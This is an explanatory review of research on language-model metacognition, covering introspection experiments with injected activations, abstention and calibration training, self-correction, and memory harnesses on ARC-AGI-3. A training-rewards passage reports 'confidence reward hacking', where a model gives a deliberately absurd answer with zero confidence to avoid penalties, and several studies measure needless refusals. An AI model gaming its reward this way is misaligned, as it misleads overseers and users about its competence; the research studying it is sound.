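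Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and learns that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To give a different answer, the model has to work out what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again.

Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best showed only about half the change that perfect self-prediction would have produced. Some of the change might have come from models choosing at random, choosing implausible options or being less consistent. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions for only three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

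### Monitoring or imitation

These results fit the view that models have limited metacognition that varies from task to task. A rival view is that models imitate how people talk about their own minds. The models' training text contains many descriptions of doubts, hunches and second thoughts, so a model could produce similar descriptions without any access to its own state.

Imitation explains at least some cases of apparent self-knowledge. Models can sometimes report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which models reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. A different model that saw only the text could guess the temperature just as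 well, so the reports gave no evidence of special access to the model's own state.

The same problem affects an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. They gave the models example sentences labeled by a probe of the models' own activations. The models could often label a new sentence correctly, and could also produce activations that matched a requested label.

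Aoki and colleagues object that the labels could be guessed from the words. If the probe separates moral from immoral sentences, the examples with one label will contain words like "help" and "kind", and a model can write another such sentence without using information about its activations. In their stricter version, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score without being told what it measured. They tested four models on three datasets. In a typical case, the probe's reading drifted upwards whether the score rewarded a higher reading, rewarded a lower one or was random. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) later found small but consistent control over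 activations in three of ten open-weight models when the sentence was fixed.

A better way to test whether a model's self-reports draw on its internal state or only on the text is to change that state and leave the text alone. If the model relies only on the text, its report should not change. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted activations that encoded an opposing belief. The models' reports about their beliefs depended on the inserted state, which is evidence against pure imitation.

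*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, tested whether a model can notice a concept injected into its activations. To get an activation pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted those on a control text. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own output.

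Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and that influence must not pass through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just express it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having recognised its own state. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought, a question it can't answer just by naming the concept. He regards this as only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

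Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail. Even in successful trials, some details they report, such as a thought being "overly intense", may be made up.

In another experiment, closer to an ordinary conversation, he put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before that reply, it answered that the word was intentional. This suggests that its answer drew on its earlier internal state and not only on the transcript.

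*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether injected patterns simply make open-weight models more inclined to answer yes. With the standard question, the released version of Gemma 3 27B never reported an injected thought when there was none. In some cases, a pattern and its exact opposite both triggered detection, which couldn't happen if detection depended only on how far a pattern pushed the model towards "yes". The researchers traced the ability to features in the layers soon after the injection point. These features respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that normally produce a "no".

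These experiments show that some of a model's reports depend on its internal state, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. They leave open whether everyday confidence works the same way. Detecting an artificial pattern for "bread" is different from detecting that a precedent is invented, and a model's high stated confidence may still reflect how people write more than any internal signal.

### Size, reasoning and post-training

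More capable models usually do better on these tests, but there are many exceptions. The newer models in Ackerman's Delegate Game tended to choose better. In Barkan and colleagues' Python forecasts, Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Liu and colleagues find that published studies generally link larger size to better metacognition. The evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 9 billion weights and from commercial models of undisclosed size, so there is little evidence about the sizes in between.

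Some abilities seem to be new. In one study from the review, GPT-5 was about as good as people at explaining how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o was not.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably improve a model's self-assessment. On the long software repairs, reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting success, and some were worse. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which longer reasoning raised accuracy but made self-assessment less accurate, although the study covered only digit-manipulation tasks. This may be because a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer. Ackerman found that models in thinking mode gave nearly all their probability to one option, which left little variation to separate good answers from bad ones.

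Post-training has stronger effects, and they go in both directions. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its reports gave no evidence that it could detect them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved at different stages of training. The ability to detect injected thoughts did not appear after training on example answers, but it did after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

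The researchers then repeated that stage with variations. Standard preference training produced a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When they trained the model only on the preferred answers, without the worse ones, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate. The comparison between answers seems to matter more than the subject matter, because preference data from any one domain produced at least some of the ability.

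Post-training can also weaken a model's self-monitoring. Liu and colleagues describe one comparison in which the post-trained version of a Llama 3 model had a slightly lower meta-d′ ratio than the base version, mainly on science questions. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning worsens calibration when it rewards only right answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. One possible remedy is to use rewards that take confidence into account. Developers can also train models to abstain.

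A model that often declines to answer may still monitor itself poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), Şenol, Bernard and Liu gave 14 models 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They scored restraint separately from the calibration of the answers the models chose to give. The combined scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1, although nearly all the models could find information that a document did contain. Models that showed more restraint were not reliably better calibrated, though 14 models are too few to rule out a link. The tests ran with reasoning turned off, so the models might behave differently in normal use.

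This makes it hard to judge from abstentions how well the leading models of late 2026 monitor their own knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon was much less likely than Claude Fable 5.2 to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. Carbon may recognise its gaps better, or it may need more certainty before it answers. Requiring it to answer the questions it skipped would help to distinguish these explanations. Its abstentions would reflect good monitoring if it got nearly all of them wrong, and general caution if it got many right.

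## Training models to act on their doubts

A model can have a usable signal of doubt and still answer with full confidence, as in the tool-use study that Liu and colleagues cite. This is a failure of control rather than of monitoring. If the lawyer's chatbot failed in this way, training might teach it to stop inventing cases by making better use of the doubt it already had, even if it learned no more tenancy law.

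### Doubt that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten models for the point where control fails. The models had 3 to 14 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the test questions were answerable. The rest were questions nobody can settle, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions missing a necessary document.

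Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any that would begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, it was not low enough to favour abstaining.

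Nguyen and colleagues found the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each candidate part of the network. They trained the gates to make a model more likely to answer when an answer existed and less likely when none did, while pushing all the gates first towards open and then towards closed. The parts whose gates resisted the push make up the "commit-abstain circuit", a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Parts that favour answering are more common in the earlier layers, and parts that favour abstaining act later, when the model has often already built up a strong preference for answering.

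The researchers then steered the models by multiplying the output of the abstention parts by up to three. False answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, averaged over the ten models, while abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Steering made the models more cautious but no better at choosing when to abstain. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of wrong decisions barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%.

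Strengthening the steering from 100 times to 1,000 times made almost no difference, and many false answers remained. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, which the model rescales to a standard size before the next layer. Once the amplified output makes up nearly all of the total, rescaling cancels any further increase. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold, by contrast, brought needless refusals close to zero.

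A small classifier that read the circuit's parts separately raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and cut needless refusals to 12.7%. So the parts carried information that the model lost when it added them together.

The steering results are the main evidence for the label "abstention-promoting", because the gating method can also give that label to a part that pushes towards answering on every question, as long as it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. The experiments also cover only questions without an available answer, so they don't show that the same circuit is at work when a real precedent exists and the model names a false one.

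### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The oldest training method is to find questions that a model gets wrong, replace their target answers with an expression of uncertainty, and train the model on the result. R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They asked the model each training question 256 times and used "I don't know" as the target if it never answered correctly.

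One method uses reinforcement learning with three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the training software samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. If both earned −1, every response would match the average and the model would learn nothing from the group. With three rewards, the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. Right answers in a group raise the average, so abstentions are reinforced less or not at all. The method therefore encourages abstention mainly on questions where the model can't find the answer.

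The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval, per 100 questions, averaged over four sets. The loss of right answers roughly measures needless refusals.

| Training | Answered | Wrong | Right | Right answers lost | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 53.1 | 32.1 | – | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 53.4 | 33.5 | 19.9 | 12.2 | 63% |
| Rewards of +1 and −1 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 36.7 | none (4.6 gained) | 63% |
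| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 51.5 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 1.1 | 40% |

R-Tuning removed many wrong answers, but the remaining answers were no more reliable than before, so skipping questions at random would have worked as well. The three-reward model answered about as many questions and lost almost no right answers. R-Tuning did better with Qwen 2.5 7B, where it cut the share of wrong answers from 73% to 54%, though the three rewards cut it to 41%. The developers of the three-reward method made these comparisons, and they may not have got the best possible results from R-Tuning.

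Even the three-reward Llama model gave twice as many wrong answers as right ones on the hardest set of questions, so it would have scored higher there by always abstaining. The method looked even better with retrieved documents, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1 to 18.8 per 100 questions and its right answers rose from 37.7 to 44.4.

Both methods require known correct answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested one that does not in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*. They measured the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer. They then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions where this average was lowest, and to repeat its original answer to the rest. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, they could not detect a difference between this method and one that used correctness labels. For Llama 3.1 8B,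 the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, compared with 14.9% when labels were used. The test had only 700 questions, so it could have missed a small difference.

However, that Llama model answered only 38% of the questions, and the smallest Qwen model answered only 8%. Asaria and colleagues report about seven useful abstentions for each wasted one, but that ratio can't apply to this setting. If the untrained Llama model answered everything, training removed about 38 wrong answers and 24 right ones per 100 questions, a ratio of less than two to one. The seven-to-one ratio probably comes from a gentler setting, at which 39% of all questions still got a wrong answer. Most of those wrong answers were confident errors, which a method based on the model's own confidence can't catch. Training on the model's own answers may reinforce them.

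### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstention is all or nothing. A lawyer might prefer to see a doubtful precedent marked "40% sure" and look it up herself, provided that the figure means something. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state such a figure, q, after each answer. The reward was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

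p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is the squared gap between stated confidence and the true probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% or 30% earns 0.27. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

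Without the correctness term, c, the honest model in the example would expect to lose 0.24, but a model that gave a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can arise on practical datasets. Adding the correctness term doesn't always prevent it. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, the honest 60% answer has an expected reward of about −0.07, which is still lower than the absurd answer's reward of 0.

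Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights on questions that came with up to ten paragraphs of text, sometimes without the relevant ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. It was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities, even though those were badly overconfident.

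A lawyer can't tell from a confidence figure for a whole answer which sentence to check. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to individual claims, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. They had no labels for individual claims and trained only on whether the final answer was right. They measured the logarithm of the improvement in the ratio of right to wrong answers. On hard mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion weights gained 0.806 by withholding whole answers, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. It gained only 0.183 by flagging claims, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the logarithm is natural, 0.183 means the ratio improved by about a fifth.

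A model expresses its uncertainty faithfully if its words match its internal state, even when that state is misleading. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which prompts for self-reflection made models' expressions of uncertainty more faithful. Training for faithfulness can go wrong unnoticed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B to estimate its chance of being right. Two of three training runs produced a model that stated 29% confidence in about 99% of its answers. Calibration improved on average, but a user could not have told from the stated confidence which answers were more likely to be right.

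### Abstaining at the right threshold

A model may abstain more often without responding to the penalty for an error. Moon tested 12 saved versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, to see whether they follow the kind of stated scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Yet raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% for the worst version, a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify.

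The models may have failed to follow the threshold because they didn't know how likely their answers were to be right. Moon tested this by telling them the probability, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still made little difference to decisions about their own answers. By contrast, the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested usually abstained more as the threshold rose.

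Training on the rule has proved difficult too. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. What it had learned also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Wu and colleagues varied the threshold during reinforcement learning and penalised errors accordingly, but this also failed.

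*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced that failure to the way the usual training software adjusts rewards. The software subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions. At a 50% threshold, a wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the abstentions get +1 and the errors −1. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the spread removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one.

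Removing the division restores the difference but lets the largest penalties dominate training. He and colleagues therefore shrank all the rewards at high thresholds, slightly at first and more as training went on. Shrinking every reward at a given threshold by the same factor doesn't change when answering is the better choice. With full shrinkage from the start, however, the model again failed to tell thresholds apart. This fits the inconclusive reinforcement-learning results of Terven and colleagues, who had used fully shrunken rewards without the division.

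With the new schedule, a model with 4 billion weights did become more cautious as the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Averaged over eight benchmarks, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points below the 90% target. This is the best evidence that one model can learn to adjust its caution on request. However, on a revised version of SimpleQA, where the model knew only about 5% of the answers, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 for ordinary training.

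Developers can also use a separate model to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a modified copy of it, the selector, to judge 8,000 of its answers. The system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated probability exceeded a threshold. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, the system answered 30.9% of trivia questions, compared with 20.2% when it used the original model's calibrated self-assessment. Of the answers given, 14.5% were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Raising the threshold can never make such a system answer more questions, so it avoids the reversals that Moon found.

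### Checking its own answer

A model that doubts its answer could recheck it instead of abstaining. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. The condition about feedback matters because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, a model that improves its answer after a search or a failed program test hasn't shown that it can recognise its own mistakes.

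*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports how often three models corrected their own errors on 500 mathematics problems each. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. The paper proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so chance could easily explain the difference.

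The same figures show why self-correction becomes riskier as models improve. Correcting 26.8% of GPT-3.5's errors adds about nine percentage points to its accuracy, so self-correction helps overall unless it also changes more than about 14% of the right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek would gain only one point from its corrections, and it would lose that point if it changed just over 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

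A Claude model in the study detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%. Presumably it often solved the problem again and got a different result without noticing anything wrong. That is useful, but it is closer to a second attempt than to self-monitoring. All three models in the study became worse at correcting their errors when they were told where the errors were.

Reasoning models weaken the conclusion of Huang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite analyses finding that these models often re-examine their own steps and that this reflection supports higher accuracy. The models plausibly learn to do this during reinforcement learning, when a program checks their final answers and rewards the correct ones, reinforcing any habit of rechecking that helps produce them. They can then use the habit without outside feedback. However, the higher accuracy doesn't prove that rechecking caused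 the gain, because the models also do more computation. Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that reflection can reinforce an error and leave the model confident in it.

How much self-review helps depends largely on the kind of mistake. A model can find an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but no amount of review will recover a precedent that its weights don't contain. The most the model could do for the lawyer by reviewing its answer is withdraw the invented case.

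### New subjects and longer jobs

Training on one subject helps on others, but the confidence figures carry over less well than the ranking of answers. On six sets of questions unlike its training data, the model trained by Damani and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.68, almost the same as on familiar questions. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, which was still much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

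When Terven and colleagues moved their selector from trivia to questions people had typed into a search engine, the selector ranked answers better than the original model did. But 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and always abstaining would have scored higher. Moon calibrated a filter on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects. At a 75% threshold, the filter also scored lower than always abstaining.

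The model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics matched Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in calibration error on SimpleQA, despite much lower accuracy. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it sounds, because a small model that gets nearly everything wrong can have a low calibration error if it always states low confidence.

Recalibrating on the new subject may not take much data. In one of Moon's tests, a filter for OLMo 3 scored lower than abstaining on every question when it was calibrated on 100 labelled questions, but higher when it was calibrated on 200. A law firm could label 200 questions about tenancy law, though it would have to check that they resembled the ones its lawyers ask.

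These experiments all used single questions or problems, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to long agent tasks. Those tasks may be harder because an agent has to decide at each step whether to continue, search, ask or stop, and it may not learn for hours whether an early choice was wrong. Training a model to say "I don't know" to a trivia question gives it no practice in abandoning a repair after forty tool calls. Even for single mathematics solutions, Wu and colleagues left the intermediate reasoning out of their confidence training because they could not define what confidence in a step should mean. A step that correctly spots an earlier mistake, for example, may be right and still make success less likely. The coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested mostly grew more overconfident as they worked.

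## Why corrections do not last, and what stored notes add

A developer can train a model to use its uncertainty better, but the lawyer can't. She can change the chatbot's answers only by changing the text in its context window.

When a user tells the model that a case it cited doesn't exist, the model becomes much less likely to cite it again and very likely to apologize. But the false citation stays in the context window along with the correction, and in a long draft the model can repeat it. The correction is lost when the user closes the conversation, and because the model's weights haven't changed, it may well produce the same case next time.

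### Old facts, lost conversations and missing practice

People who complain that a chatbot "doesn't learn" may mean different things, one of which is that its facts are out of date. Every model has a knowledge cut-off, the date at which its developer stopped collecting training text. If an appeal court overturned a tenancy decision a month after that date, the model would still describe the old law. The cut-off is blurry because people go on writing about a judgment for years, so the training text contains little about the last few months it covers. The usual fix is to let the model search for newer information.

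Forgetting a conversation is a different failure. The system received the lawyer's correction but didn't keep it. A search of the web or a case-law database won't recover that correction, but a saved note might.

A chatbot's failure to improve with practice is harder to fix than a missing fact, which someone could look up. A trainee who drafts a hundred briefs gets better at it, while a chatbot starts its hundredth with the same weights as its first. A checklist built from earlier mistakes would help, though perhaps not as much as practice helps the trainee.

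A model can overcome one of these problems and still have the others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cut-off. The model could work out an unfamiliar game from what it saw while playing, but without saved notes it would have to do so again the next day.

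### Learning inside the window

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a shift in the field from learning during training to learning "at inference time", when someone is using the model. A worked example or correction in the prompt takes effect immediately, but this kind of learning has limits in length, cost and accuracy.

A window can fill quickly in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI agents. The model receives each screen as text representing a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. According to OpenAI, the benchmark's official set-up dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen needs at least 4,096 characters, one per cell, so the window held at most 42 screens. If the model had discovered what a switch did 50 screens earlier, that discovery would no longer be in the window.

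The cost of a long conversation also grows faster than its length, because the software resends the earlier text with every exchange. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 100 exchanges, but the software has sent the model about 5 million tokens in total. Providers can reuse some of the earlier computation, which lowers the bill but doesn't free any space in the context window.

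OpenAI notes that performance can drop slightly as the context window fills. Newer models aren't always better at using long texts. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' test of long-context reasoning.

When the context window fills up, the software can delete the oldest text or use compaction, which replaces that text with a summary. Deletion is crude but workable. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes a prize-winning agent called The Duck that can play indefinitely by discarding its oldest messages and keeping only its instructions and recent history. OpenAI uses compaction in its products.

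### How notes are written, found and spoiled

A system that puts saved notes back into the context window needs a way to choose what to keep, and in ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up the model makes that choice. One of Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other notes list the coordinates to click for each control.

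*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses, and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context window is replaced. Recording rejected hypotheses is sensible because an agent that forgot them would waste moves testing them again.

The alternative is to keep everything. An agent built with the Strands Agents software kit has each new board added to a log file, which it can search with text-search commands or its own scripts. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track with a similar idea, a complete history that the model searches with code.

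A full log loses nothing, but the model has to search it at the right moment. Suppose the lawyer's system has saved a note that the invented case doesn't exist. A week later she asks for a draft of the whole brief without mentioning the case, so a search based on her words may not find the note. A second search, using the names of the cases cited in the finished draft, probably would. Putting every note in every prompt avoids this problem until there are too many notes to fit.

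Notes also need rewriting as they pile up. The ARC-AGI-3 agent in Karten's *Continual Harness* can edit its own memories and skills, and its Refiner component runs after the player loses or completes a level. Each rewrite may drop a detail. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. Qualifications are easy to lose, so "don't cite commercial leases for this client" could become "don't cite leases".

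False notes can get in because the user was mistaken, the agent read an unreliable web page, or the model guessed and the system saved the guess as a fact. A note can also be true when written and false later. Astra's note about turn 5 was out of date as soon as the player moved, although the turn number makes that obvious. If a note says "The client is two months behind with the rent", a reader can't tell how old it is unless someone adds a date. A hallucination in an ordinary chat disappears with the chat, but a false note can affect every conversation into which the system loads it.

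In a game, an agent can check its notes by making a move. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a research set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built their whole system on this idea. Their agent writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the history of play, and uses it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this system, compared with 13.33% in the official set-up with the same weights. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because whenever Sol scored below 80 on a game, it replayed the game at a higher effort setting and the researchers kept the better result. However, these replays can't explain most of the gap.

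Few of the lawyer's notes could be tested like this, because no quick experiment can show whether a client's tenancy began in March or May. At best, a memory system can record each note's source and date, so that she or another program can check the note against the lease.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest test so far of how much the handling of memory matters, because ARC Prize ran the same model on the same games with two kinds of software around it. The games don't explain their rules or goals, so a player has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning, and then plan.

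The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. A model that forgets a rule and uses extra moves to rediscover it therefore loses marks even if it wins, and a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

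ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for every effort setting on a set of unpublished games. Its standard harness, or surrounding software, lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and compact long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
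|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The often-quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each column, so they come from different effort settings. At high effort in both, the gap is 45 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Its runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

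The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model still has in its context window when it chooses a move. ARC Prize's testing policy defines them by how they manage context. It also rules out web search and code execution unless the published configuration lists them, so extra tools don't explain the difference in results.

OpenAI had already found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

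In Astra's bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to none, the adapter still scored 96.7%, 34 points higher than maximum effort in the standard harness. If that setting really does switch private reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve between moves, and most of the 61.5-point gap in that row must come from compaction or something else in the adapter. So the popular explanation, that Astra did better because it could remember its thoughts, is at best incomplete.

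Memory may not be the only cause. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so removing it both takes away information and puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. To separate the two effects, ARC Prize could keep the reasoning but delete the old screens, or do the reverse. Repeating the runs would also help, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is hard to explain and may partly be chance.

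The gap varies widely among other models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is presumably its adapter score, since the table's figures for the other two models match their adapter scores. If so, Fable 5.2 loses only about 17 points in the standard harness, compared with 48 for Argon. Fable 5.2 may write better notes, or its training may have been closer to the standard conditions.

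ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score matters more. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down, and that a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model in isolation, and that its settings are the ones its customers use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score is the better guide to what a model can do by itself, and the adapter score is the better guide to what the lawyer would get from a finished product.

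Comparing scores across the two harnesses can badly mislead. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a still enormous gain that came from the better model.

### Notes or new weights

Stored notes might make it unnecessary to change a model's weights after release. The best evidence is how much scores vary when the weights stay the same. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and to about 95% with the system built by Zeng and colleagues. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and argues that system design, not model capability alone, can produce top performance on long tasks. Frieder's agents, running a compressed open model on a single graphics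 processor, reached 75.56% without training any weights on the test games.

The lawyer can also read, correct or delete a note without affecting what the model knows about other subjects. Changing one fact in the weights is much less predictable.

Some of these scores depend a good deal on the people who built the systems. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers had built their understanding of the first game into the harness, and this didn't help with the second. This objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's adapter, because OpenAI built those features for general use.

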